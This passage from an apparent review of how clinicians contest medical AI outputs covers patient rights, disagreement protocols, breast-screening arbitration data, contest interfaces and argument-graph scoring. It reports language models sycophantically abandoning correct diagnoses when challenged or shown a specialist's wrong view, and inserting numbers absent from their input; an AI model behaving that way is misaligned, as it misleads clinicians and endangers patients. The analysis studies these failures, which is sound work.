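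Nguyen and colleagues start from the care team. They want review, correction and override to be possible throughout decision-making, and they present role-based contestation as a way to preserve clinical responsibility. This fits the pharmacist, whose duty to object comes from her job. The ward's table is one way to apply this idea. Trials would need to test whether dividing rights this way improves care.

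### What patients want, and what they can refuse

Patients have said they want to be able to correct AI as well as be told about it. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 people between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants wanted to be able to dispute and correct an algorithm's recommendation if they thought it was wrong, and to choose whether a clinician used an AI tool in their care. Most felt strongly that an algorithm should not act on its own, and they expected their clinicians to protect them from its mistakes.

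They also had evidence to contribute. Some had found errors in their own health records, and one described "a lot of different things in my medical chart that are inaccurate". This supports giving patients a way to correct the input, even if someone else has to check the correction before it enters the record. The man on the ward, for example, had information that no agent had about what happened when he stopped the drug.

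The study's participants spoke before chatbots built on language models were widely used, and none reported any experience of AI in their own care. The sample was 93% white, and 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, so they were probably more prepared than most patients to dispute a medical record. The groups are good evidence that some patients want these rights, but they can't be used to estimate how many of a hospital's patients would use them.

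Yu raises the objection that a right to refuse means little without a clinically reasonable alternative. Suppose the man asks for a medication review that does not involve the agent. He can have one if the ward still has enough pharmacist hours, but if the hospital cut those hours when it bought the agent, refusing the agent means going without a review. A hospital that promises patients a choice therefore has to include the staff time for the alternative in the cost of the agent.

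This objection applies less to the right to contest than to the right to refuse, because a contest can succeed without a second pathway if someone reads the letter and changes the proposal. But that person needs time to read it. Yu asks that patients be able to question a recommendation, ask for clarification and get a human review or a further clinical assessment, all of which require the same staff.

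Geriatric patients may also be unable to contest anything. A patient with delirium cannot weigh the risk of a fall against that of a racing heart, and Yu notes that decisions then involve the patient's preferences, a surrogate's authority and clinical necessity, which may conflict. The ward's table therefore includes a carer in the patient's row, but it does not cover what happens if the man's daughter wants the agent kept out of his care and his son does not. Yu treats such disputes as an open problem, along with the possibility that the patients who would gain most from these rights are the least able to exercise them. A ward could reduce the second problem by having the nurse ask each patient about past trouble with a drug before anyone stops it, so that the patient does not have to know that a procedure for contesting the agent exists.

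In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether staff should tell patients when the clinician and the AI disagree. The beta-blocker case suggests a partial answer. If the agent had used another patient's blood pressure and the pharmacist had corrected it within ten minutes, telling the man would have given him nothing to decide. But when the dispute is about which of two risks he should run, he is the person most entitled to a say, and staff cannot ask him without explaining the choice.

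### Defer, overrule, or ask another physician

The adjudicator in the example settled a dispute between two people. Most of the literature on settlement covers a simpler case, where one clinician and one AI system disagree. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) identify three usual answers and test each on an imaginary patient.

A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease arrives with sudden shortness of breath. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An imaginary AI system, with a good five-year record in routine care, recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather give no drug and watch closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, afraid of blood thinners. Small clots of this kind may not always need treatment,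 and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

Under the first answer, the physician defers to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a practitioner who takes evidence seriously will align her verdict with a system that has greater knowledge, even though this is hard to reconcile with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that are equally confident in different diagnoses, and think deferring could seem reasonable if the algorithm had learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that Dr Parker and the system have different evidence. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but it lacks information about this patient's worries and how stable the patient looks. They add that papers often overstate how well AI performs against physicians, and that accuracy is a poor measure for judging a choice of treatment.

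The second answer is that the physician overrules the AI. Clinicians should be able to do this under guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, and under the EU's AI Act. But these texts don't specify when a clinician should use the power, and a clinician who only accepts or rejects a recommendation can miss a useful warning in it. Dr Parker might instead reconsider her own plan and prescribe a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system had proposed. Pozzi and colleagues also worry about people overruling a system that is right. They found little documentation of this in medicine, so they cite a roller-coaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, where staff had overruled a computerised safety system.

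Kempt and Nagel give a third answer, a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second physician's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. They argue that two physicians, unlike a physician and an AI system, can exchange reasons and share responsibility on equal terms. Pozzi and colleagues object that there may not be time for a second opinion when a patient has a clot in the lung, and that the second physician may propose yet another treatment. The rule also provides no check when the physician and the system agree. If Dr Parker and the system made the same mistake, nobody would call for another opinion, and their agreement would make her more confident.

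Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should handle every type of disagreement. They want the response to depend on whether the two sides differ over the evidence, its weight or what matters to the patient. Their argument is persuasive against rules that name the winner in advance, but less so against rules that only set who decides and by when. The ward's procedure sets only those two things, so it left the adjudicator free to choose a lower dose that nobody had proposed. Without such a procedure, whoever has the authority to sign would settle most disagreements by signing.

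### Testing the three answers in breast screening

Unlike a thought experiment, breast screening can show how often each answer goes wrong, because its central decision is yes or no and cancers that readers miss tend to appear later. Many programmes have two people read each mammogram, then settle disagreements by consensus (the readers discuss the case, often with a senior colleague) or arbitration (others decide). According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, two radiologists in Norway's programme each score every breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus and the programme recalled 3.2% of women for further tests, so more than half of the cases discussed did not lead to a recall.

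Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system as a third reader alongside two radiologists at six German sites. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any case that a radiologist or the AI flagged as suspicious went to a consensus conference. The study found 115 breast cancers among 15,356 women. Its figures allow a comparison of the three answers on the same women.

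| Rule when AI and radiologists disagree | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI and recall everyone it flags | 1,223 | 102 |
| Overrule the AI and use only the radiologists' referrals | 689 | 105 |
| Discuss every case that anyone flags | 838 | 115 |

Deferring to the AI would have missed 13 cancers that it rated below its threshold, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. Overruling it would have missed ten that only the AI flagged. Discussion found all of these, but the AI's flags sent 861 additional cases to the conference, an increase of 61%. That is 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer.

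The comparison is biased in the conference's favour. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if the conference recommended no further tests, and the conference dismissed 712 of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged. A cancer among those 712 would therefore not appear in the table. Researchers have to follow the women for years to find out how often a panel is wrong when it dismisses an AI's warning.

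### How often panels dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested AI as a second reader on old mammograms from two NHS screening centres in London. They had 39 months of follow-up on 45,602 women. One arm used the two original readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated afresh the 8,732 cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall.

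The arm with the AI did about as well as the arm with two humans. After arbitration, the AI arm detected 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. Both detection rates look low because the totals include cancers that appeared up to three years later. The AI arm needed 46% fewer first and second readings but 53% more arbitrations. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time falls by 40%.

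The panels overruled the AI on 93 women it had flagged who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the next round found 52. The other 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening. The table lists these cases alongside the AI's false alarms. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

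| Women whom the AI flagged | Number | Panel overruled the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The panels were good at keeping cancers that the original readers had also found, though at the first centre many of these never reached a panel because the AI and the first reader agreed. For cancers that surfaced later, the panels overruled the AI about as often as they did for its false alarms, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. Arbitration reduced the share of interval cancers flagged from 32% to 9% in the AI arm and from 15% to 6% in the human arm, which removed most of the AI's apparent advantage.

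Overall, the panels caught 74% of the AI's wrong recalls and overturned about 21% of its correct ones. The second figure is a false override rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer makes wrong. Panels also dismissed about 59% of the later cancers that either reader had flagged when both readers were human, compared with 75% when the AI was the second reader. The difference may arise because panels distrust the AI, or because the AI flags fainter signs than people do.

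Some of these dismissals were sensible on the evidence available. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known position, the AI had correctly flagged the woman but failed to mark the right place on the image. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also marked other areas. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not use, and a panel that saw no change since the last one had reason to be less concerned. Cancer was also uncommon among the cases the panels reviewed, since 93% of their arbitrations concerned women without it.

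Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have sent those 93 women for further tests, but also 2,307 women who had no cancer, or 25 for each cancer. In the AI arm, arbitration led to about four needless recalls per cancer. Where the AI had marked the wrong place, further tests might also have found nothing. The study therefore does not support automatic deference to the AI, but it does provide cases in which people overruled a system that was right, of which Pozzi and colleagues found few in medicine. The panels' decisions did not affect any patient's care. The study tested only one AI system, and several of its authors work for Google.

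Other studies show parts of the same problem:

- In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of cases that an AI flagged after routine reading found 11 additional cancers. Human arbitrators had already considered four of them.
- *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a German "safety net" that prompts a radiologist to look again at an examination read as normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 prompts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those cancers all came from accepted prompts, so they measure what the prompts gained and not what the 1,156 refusals cost.
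- In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), individual second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of the 45, the AI had flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed it. The researchers had added cancers to the set, so the rate would be lower in ordinary screening.

The problem is older than AI. A disagreement between human readers remains a warning sign even after someone has settled it. In a Norwegian study, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Radiologists had discussed 26.1% of them at a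 consensus conference after the previous screening, though the programme usually discusses only about 10% of cases. They had investigated 13.5% further without finding cancer and had dismissed the rest of those discussed, roughly one in eight of all the interval cancers.

### Checking the adjudicator

Dismissing a contest should therefore start a period of closer observation. If the ward's adjudicator had rejected the nurse's challenge and stopped the beta-blocker, the order should have included pulse checks over the following days and a date to review the decision. The same applies when the adjudicator sides with the staff against a warning from the agent. The ward can then count how many dismissed warnings came true, as Warren and colleagues did, although a wrong choice of treatment is harder to recognise afterwards than a missed cancer.

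The ward also needs to avoid treating the adjudicator's opinion as the truth when it measures the agent's performance. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), expert radiologists reviewed 26,505 disagreements between an AI system and the people reporting chest X-rays, and the trial used their verdicts as the gold standard. No better judge was available for so many images, but this method marks the AI wrong whenever it disagrees with the expert, even if the expert is mistaken. The trial's discussion mentions patients who were diagnosed with cancer after a reporter had dismissed the AI's finding. On review, only a few of these cases involved a definite error by the reporter, and the authors call for a closer look at them.

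More arbiters might catch more mistakes, but they take more time. In the prospective breast screening study that found 11 additional cancers, the AI workflow's estimated reduction in human readings was 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three. A ward would probably start with one arbiter and keep a panel for decisions that are hard to reverse.

When a ward uses several agents, the adjudicator should also see where they disagreed. Agents that read one another's outputs can settle on the same mistake, and a single final recommendation then looks better supported than it is. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, lists independent sources of evidence, reports of disagreement and human arbitration as remedies. Clinicians who tried *CHORAL* (2026), a multi-agent system that assesses prognosis from patient-generated data, described how seeing disagreements helped them. One said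 that with a single agent, a clinician who disagreed with its judgement still had to work out which part of the reasoning was wrong. Another saw that one agent had interpreted the data differently and went back to the patient's data to decide which interpretation had better support. These interview accounts do not establish that the clinicians' challenges were correct.

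## Designing the screen on which a clinician challenges an output

A nurse may have the right to question an agent's proposal, but if her screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the hospital won't learn why she disagreed. *ConGaIT* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) and *Motion2Meaning* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) describe two related dashboards that ask for the reason and reply to it. Both dashboards estimate the stage of a patient's Parkinson's disease from how the patient walks.

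### Contest and Justify

Both systems were trained on the same public recordings of 93 people with Parkinson's disease and 73 without it, made with sensors that measured how hard each foot pressed on the ground. A neural network takes a ten-second window of walking and predicts a stage on the Hoehn and Yahr scale, which neurologists use to grade the disease. In Motion2Meaning, the possible predictions are healthy, stage 2, stage 2.5 and stage 3. The network classified 89% of 935 test windows correctly, so a clinician who accepted every prediction would be wrong about one time in nine.

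Both papers call their procedure for disputing a prediction "Contest and Justify". It has five steps:

1. The screen shows the predicted stage as a hypothesis, next to the walking data and a picture of which parts of the signal influenced the network.
2. A clinician who doubts the stage picks a ground. "Factual error" means that the input data are wrong, "normative conflict" that the stage contradicts clinical knowledge or the patient's situation, and "reasoning flaw" that the network relied on an implausible part of the signal.
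3. A language model writes a justification from the prediction, the evidence and the clinician's challenge.
4. The clinician accepts the answer or overrides the prediction.
5. The system stores the whole exchange in a log that nobody can alter later.

Asking clinicians to state the ground for a challenge helps the hospital send the problem to the right person. A technician can check a faulty sensor, but a network that keeps reacting to noise in the signal should go to its developers.

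The three grounds do not cover cases where the system lacked a relevant fact. Suppose a patient with mild disease has sprained his ankle, and the network classifies him as stage 2.5 because of his limp. The sensors measured the limp correctly, and the network used the right part of the signal. The clinician knows about the ankle, which is the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues rank highest, but the closest label is "normative conflict". A designer could add a fourth ground, "relevant fact missing", with a field for the fact and its source. On the geriatric ward, the cardiologist's scanned letter would go there.

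Both systems also let the same clinician raise and settle a contest, which suits a neurologist working alone in a clinic. But the ward's pharmacist can't overrule the medication agent's proposal to stop a beta-blocker, so her screen would have to pass an unresolved contest to the adjudicator. ConGaIT takes its roles from Dignum and colleagues but makes the clinician the beneficiary, the person the decision affects, and gives the patient no way to start a contest.

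### A warning when two explanations diverge

A clinician reading many predictions needs some idea of which ones to doubt. *Motion2Meaning* tries to help by explaining each prediction in two ways. Grad-CAM highlights the stretches of the signal on which the network focuses, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the prediction to estimate how much each data point contributed to it. The two explanations would diverge if, for example, the network focused on the right footstep but based its answer on a sensor glitch within it.

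To measure the divergence, the software puts both explanations on a common scale. Let g(t) and r(t) be their values at time step t. The software flags every step at which |g(t) − r(t)| > 0.5, joins neighbouring flagged steps into regions and computes

discrepancy = time steps inside flagged regions / all time steps.

In a ten-second window of 1,000 steps, a 7.5% discrepancy means the explanations differ for about three-quarters of a second. In this design, clinician review is mandatory when the discrepancy exceeds a set threshold.

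In a test on 30 cases, the average discrepancy was about five times as high for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The paper's abstract gives 7.45% and 1.56%, while its body gives 7.56% and 1.45%. This inconsistency is too small to affect the argument, and someone may have swapped the decimals.

The averages are encouraging, but only six of the 30 predictions were wrong, and one or two extreme cases could produce much of the gap. A hospital also can't tell from an average how many errors a given threshold would flag, or how many correct predictions it would flag with them. A plain rule that flags low confidence might work just as well as the new signal, but the paper does not compare the two. In its example of a wrong prediction, the discrepancy was 6.5% and the network's confidence was 0.462, compared with 0.8% and 0.821 in its example of a correct one.

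Some errors would produce no warning. If someone attached another patient's recording to the file, both methods could still agree perfectly about how the network had read it. The same is true of the sprained ankle. Low discrepancy is a sign that two explanations of the calculation match, but the clinician still has to check whether the calculation used the right facts.

### Thirty cases and no clinicians

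Nguyen, Do and colleagues used the same 30 cases to test the language model that responds when a clinician contests a prediction, trying both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model the network's prediction and confidence, three measurements of the patient's walk, and the discrepancy results. Each model then had to keep or replace the predicted stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
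| Correct predictions kept | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Wrong predictions put right | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Correct answers at the end | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

The network alone gave 24 correct answers, and each language model raised that total by one. Nguyen, Do and colleagues conclude that Llama 4 is more responsive to contestation than GPT-4o, because it corrected 33% of the errors and GPT-4o corrected 17%. That difference is a single case, and their measure of self-correction doesn't count the correct prediction that Llama 4 changed to a wrong one.

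No clinician took part in this test. The prompt had no field for a clinician's ground for contesting, so neither model answered a challenge from a person. The experiment shows what happens when one model reviews another model's prediction with some extra data. The paper's "human-centered evaluation" consists of automatic measures of the text, such as sentence length and syllables per word. Nguyen, Do and colleagues say a study with neurologists is still needed and should measure review time and how often clinicians contest.

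The researchers automatically checked whether each number in the models' explanations appeared in the input. About a quarter did not (25% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama 4). Some of these may have been legitimate, such as the normal range for a measurement, but designers should worry that a clinician would have to work out which. The replies were also long, between about 500 and 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the examples, or very roughly 400 to 600 words. Few physicians with forty proposals to get through would read many replies of that length.

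### What a contestability score of 0.970 means

ConGaIT's evaluation took a different form. Nguyen and Do scored their own system on the Contestability Assessment Scale, which Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, designed as a way to compare systems. An assessor scores eight properties, divides each score by its maximum, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up:

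CAS = Σ λₚ · sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ,

where sₚ is the score for property p, sₚᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible score and λₚ is the weight. The weights sum to 1, so the total lies between 0 and 1. The table compares ConGaIT with an example that Moreira and colleagues work through, a hospital system that reads chest X-rays.

| Property | Weight | What earns the highest score | ConGaIT | X-ray system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
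| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that is explainable in itself | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | Access beyond experts | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Full marks on five aspects of record-keeping | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safeguards | 0.12 | Protection from retaliation or harm | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Continuous learning from contests | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
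| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten practical features, such as set deadlines | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.970** | **0.551** |

The last two properties depend on users' experience, but no real users tried ConGaIT. Nguyen and Do used GPT-4 and TinyTroupe, a Microsoft tool for simulating people, to simulate a general neurologist, a senior specialist and a research clinician. The scores of 9 out of 10 and 42 out of 50 came from these simulations. Such a simulation may help a designer find an obvious fault before asking neurologists to test the screen. It is not evidence that neurologists would find the screen easy to use, especially since ConGaIT's justifications were written by GPT-4o, a model closely related to GPT-4.

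Real clinicians could hardly have changed the total. Even if they had given both properties zero, ConGaIT would still have scored 0.848, because the other six properties carry 86% of the weight.

Some of those six scores also look generous. On the scale, explainability earns 1 point out of 2 when software explains an opaque model after the fact, as ConGaIT does with its neural network. Openness earns 1 point when only experts can contest, and ConGaIT's contest screen is for clinicians. Correcting both scores lowers the total to 0.760. Nguyen and Do also give full marks for auditing and adaptivity. They describe a log that could support an audit and later refinement of the model, but they report no external audit and no learning from contests. With 1 point for each, the total would be 0.660.

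The larger problem for a hospital is that none of the eight properties measures how many wrong outputs are corrected when users contest them. Moreira and colleagues include a success rate in their formal definition of contestability, using the rate for the group of users that succeeds least often, but their scale omits it. Adding it would not be enough, because a system that gave in to every objection would have a perfect success rate but would also change correct outputs to wrong ones.

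The scale is more useful as a checklist than as a score. In the X-ray example, it shows that patients have no way to appeal and that only IT staff can read the logs. But its total is a poor guide to what to fix first. Moreira and colleagues' easier improvements, which include telling patients their rights and creating a formal appeal, raise ease of contestation from 2 to 5. That increase adds only 0.021 to the total, whereas replacing the opaque model with an inherently explainable one adds 0.150.

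### Showing where the agents disagreed

A dialogue like the one in ConGaIT begins after the system has reached a single answer. Heart2Mind (2025), a system for diagnosing psychiatric disorders from wearable heart monitors, is similar. According to *CHORAL*, it combines explanations with a conversation in which the clinician can examine and contest the prediction, but focuses less on how a judgement develops.

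CHORAL, the multi-agent system for psychiatric prognosis, keeps that development visible. One agent first summarises how a patient's sleep, movement, phone use and reported symptoms have changed. Four others, covering depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, then assess this summary before seeing one another's conclusions. A coordinating agent merges the four assessments, and the four agents review the merged version for up to three rounds. The clinician first sees the main findings and can then open each agent's original assessment, its objections to the merged version, and the evidence for and against particular claims.

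The effect of merging is a good reason to keep the original outputs. On data from 74 college students, CHORAL correctly forecast 118 of 295 deteriorations. Without the coordinating agent that merges the outputs, it forecast 137, but it also raised false alerts in 20.7% of the cases that stayed stable, compared with 14.4% for the full system. Merging therefore removed many false alerts but also some correct ones, which a clinician who saw only the merged result could not recover.

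Fourteen psychiatry residents and eight board-certified psychiatrists each reviewed four prepared cases, two with CHORAL and two with a single agent that did the whole task at once. They rated both systems on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows whether the difference in ratings remained statistically significant after a correction for asking several questions.

| How well the system supported the clinician in ... | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant |
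|---|---|---|---|
| Finding alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Finding grounds for a challenge | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Tracing the evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Avoiding an inappropriate judgement | 5.32 | 5.43 | No |

These ratings measure perceived support. Measuring reliance would require counting how often clinicians accepted correct forecasts and challenged wrong ones. The researchers could have counted this, because the cases came from students whose later symptoms were already on record, but they asked for opinions instead. There were many errors to catch, since only 29% of CHORAL's alerts about a coming deterioration were right. *CHORAL* says that the ratings do not show that clinicians relied on the system to the right degree.

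A visible debate between agents could increase trust without adding any scrutiny if the reader never opens the details. One psychiatrist said they probably would not read every exchange between the agents, but felt a little more comfortable knowing that the agents had checked the answer "from several angles". But all of CHORAL's agents run on the same language model, so they may share its mistakes.

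The study also compared two complete systems that differed in their agents, their searches for further evidence and what they displayed. The displayed disagreements may explain the higher ratings, but the study can't isolate their effect.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

The simplest way to contest a language model's answer is to ask whether it is sure. A designer could put this question on a button, and clinicians can already type it into any chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice said that language models can sound very certain, and that their limits become apparent only when someone challenges them.

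Asking "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information lowered language models' overall diagnostic accuracy in an evaluation of ten models on written cases. The models changed more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong diagnoses to correct ones. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes this evaluation but doesn't give the size of the effect. The original study is most likely *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (Samsel, Dharma and colleagues, 2026), which appears in the reference list of Di Palma and colleagues' paper.

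A little algebra shows why the damage is hard to avoid. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, and w the share of wrong answers that it puts right. The accuracy after the question is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w.

A challenge lowers accuracy when the correct answers the model abandons outnumber the wrong answers it repairs, which happens when a·c is greater than (1 − a)w. If a model is right 80% of the time and abandons one correct answer in ten, it loses 8 percentage points and would have to repair 40% of its wrong answers to win them back. A model that is right 95% of the time would lose 9.5 points at the same rate and could gain at most 5. An empty challenge can therefore lower accuracy more when the model is better.

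Random variation is unlikely to explain an excess of changes from right to wrong. If the second answer were just another draw from the same distribution, changes in each direction would be equally common on average. The excess suggests that the question itself affects the answer. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) builds a measure that separates agreement with the user from random instability.

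Researchers call the tendency to adopt a user's view sycophancy. The word "sure" contains no alternative diagnosis, but it does imply doubt, and other experiments show what happens when the user supplies the wrong answer as well:

- In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models answered 1,273 medical questions in each run. Turning a question into an ordinary dialogue changed accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient held a biased belief.
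- *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models against mistaken beliefs of different strengths. In one example, a patient mentioned a syndrome that the researchers had made up, and within a single turn it replaced the model's correct diagnosis.
- In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, five models saw cases with a wrong diagnosis in the prompt. When the prompt attributed that diagnosis to a specialist, the models' combined accuracy fell to 35.5%, and the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.92 times as high as without the attribution.

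The last result matters most for a contest screen because its users are specialists. The models' stated confidence was also about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

Models differ in how easily they change their answers, but choosing a steadier one is difficult. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, put ten models under escalating pressure in medical conversations and found that Google's Gemini models resisted most. In the dental radiology study, Gemini had the highest accuracy without a misleading cue but one of the largest drops in accuracy when a cue was added. Repeating the challenge may not help either. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested an earlier generation of models and found that sycophantic behaviour, once it appeared, persisted 78.5% of the time.

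These experiments used written cases and simulated users. In practice clinicians do not contest outputs at random. If a pharmacist objects mostly to wrong proposals, a model that always gives way will usually be right to do so. But the correction then comes entirely from her judgement, and contesting the output is the same as overriding it, except that she has more text to read. She may also take the model's new answer as independent support for her own. One of the German trainees described "a false sense of security" when a model arrives at the same idea as the physician.

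A hospital can test for this before staff use the screen. Using stored cases from the silent trial, a tester objects to correct outputs without evidence, sometimes under a senior physician's name. The tester also objects to wrong outputs and attaches the fact that refutes them. A usable system keeps nearly all the correct outputs and changes nearly all the wrong ones. Motion2Meaning's 30 cases could have been used for a small version of this test if the prompt had included a clinician's challenge.

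### Choices for the designer

The first design choice is how the clinician states the challenge. Picking a reason from a menu takes seconds, and the hospital can count the reasons. If thirty of forty challenges in a month concern missing documents, the fault probably lies in how records reach the agent. Free text lets the clinician record a fact that the menu doesn't cover, like the sprained ankle. A screen can easily combine the two, with a short menu, one line of text and a link to the evidence. A nurse who wants to block a dose for an hour should not have to supply evidence, since she may have only the patient's word and a good reason to worry.

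More depends on what a challenge does to the output. Letting a language model rewrite the result immediately is fast and would repair some errors, but the findings on "Are you sure?" are a strong reason against it. It is safer to leave the original output visible, mark it as contested and apply the ward's default until new evidence arrives or an authorised person decides. If the challenge concerns a factual error, the system can correct the input and rerun the original model, which involves no persuasion. Argument graphs extend this to the claims behind a recommendation. Direct editing, as on the review screen of g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients, is quicker still for an obvious mistake, but it records no reason unless the screen prompts for one.

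A language model can reply to a challenge at night, and both models in the Motion2Meaning test took under 15 seconds, while a pharmacist may need an hour. But the model cannot take responsibility for refusing a challenge, and many of the numbers in its reply may need checking. The model could instead collect the relevant measurements and documents, each with a link to its source, and a named person could write the answer. This takes staff time for every challenge, so it makes most sense where a wrong output could do serious harm.

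If a model takes part, the designer also decides what to tell it about the challenger. Including the challenger's role would help the model give due weight to expertise, such as a cardiologist's opinion about a heart drug. But in the dental radiology study, attaching a specialist's name to a wrong diagnosis made it more persuasive. The screen can use the challenger's role to decide which colleague receives the challenge, and pass only the evidence to the model.

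The psychiatrists who tried *CHORAL* valued seeing its agents' disagreements, but some said they would not read a full debate during a visit, when they already have the record, the medication list and the patient to attend to. They wanted to know where the agents disagreed, what changed and what remained open. A screen could show those three things in a few lines and keep the rest one click away, with a longer version for preparation before the visit. Designers would need to decide separately whether clinicians should see any of it before forming their own view, because the order and form of explanations can affect accuracy.

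Warning signals such as Motion2Meaning's can force a review or only suggest one. A forced review is harder to skip when staff are busy, but if most warnings are false, staff will learn to click through them. With either design, reviewers may assume that an unflagged output is correct. The ward can limit this by also sending a random sample of unflagged outputs for review, which would show how many errors the signal misses.

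Finally, an unalterable log preserves who objected and why, but it doesn't flag the beta-blocker proposal as disputed for the discharge agent. The software also has to record which later outputs relied on the proposal and mark them as provisional as soon as the nurse presses the button. Tracking these links takes more engineering than keeping a log, but without that tracking, someone has to find every affected entry by hand while the patient waits for his evening dose.

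## Using argument graphs so that a correction changes the result

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that a correction typed into a prompt has no guaranteed effect, because a language model's output is partly random. If a pharmacist tells a model that it overlooked a patient's kidney failure, the model may repeat its recommendation in other words, or drop it as readily as it would for a mistaken objection.

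In an argument graph, a language model writes the arguments for and against a recommendation, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from them. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who adds a contraindication to a proposed drug. The software then recalculates the whole graph and may withdraw its recommendation of the drug. The formula gives the same result for the same graph, no matter who edits it or how firmly they word the objection.

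### How the formula works

Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the formula accounts for the other arguments. Supporters raise the strength of the argument they point to and attackers lower it, giving that argument its final strength. The recommendation is the argument at the root of the graph.

Suppose the medication agent proposes dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, for a 79-year-old woman with an irregular heart rhythm. The recommendation starts with a neutral score of 0.5. The supporting argument, "the drug lowers her risk of a stroke", scores 0.8. The attacking argument, "at her age the kidneys may clear it too slowly", scores 0.4. The ward accepts recommendations with a final score above 0.5.

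Freedman and colleagues use a formula called DF-QuAD (short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the supporters, whose strengths are s₁ to sₘ, into one number:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ).

It combines the attackers into A in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. If b is the base score, the final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) when S is at least as large as A, and
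b − b(A − S) when A is larger.

Here S is 0.8 and A is 0.4, so the recommendation's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7 and the agent recommends the drug. Then a blood test shows kidney failure. A clinician documents it and raises the attacker's score to 0.9. The recommendation's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the software withdraws the recommendation.

Clinicians can also add arguments. In the beta-blocker case, the proposal to stop the drug had one supporting argument, based on the falls and the drop in blood pressure. That argument has a score of 0.8, which on its own gives the proposal a score of 0.9. If the pharmacist adds the cardiologist's letter as an attacking argument with a score of 0.9, the proposal's score drops to 0.45.

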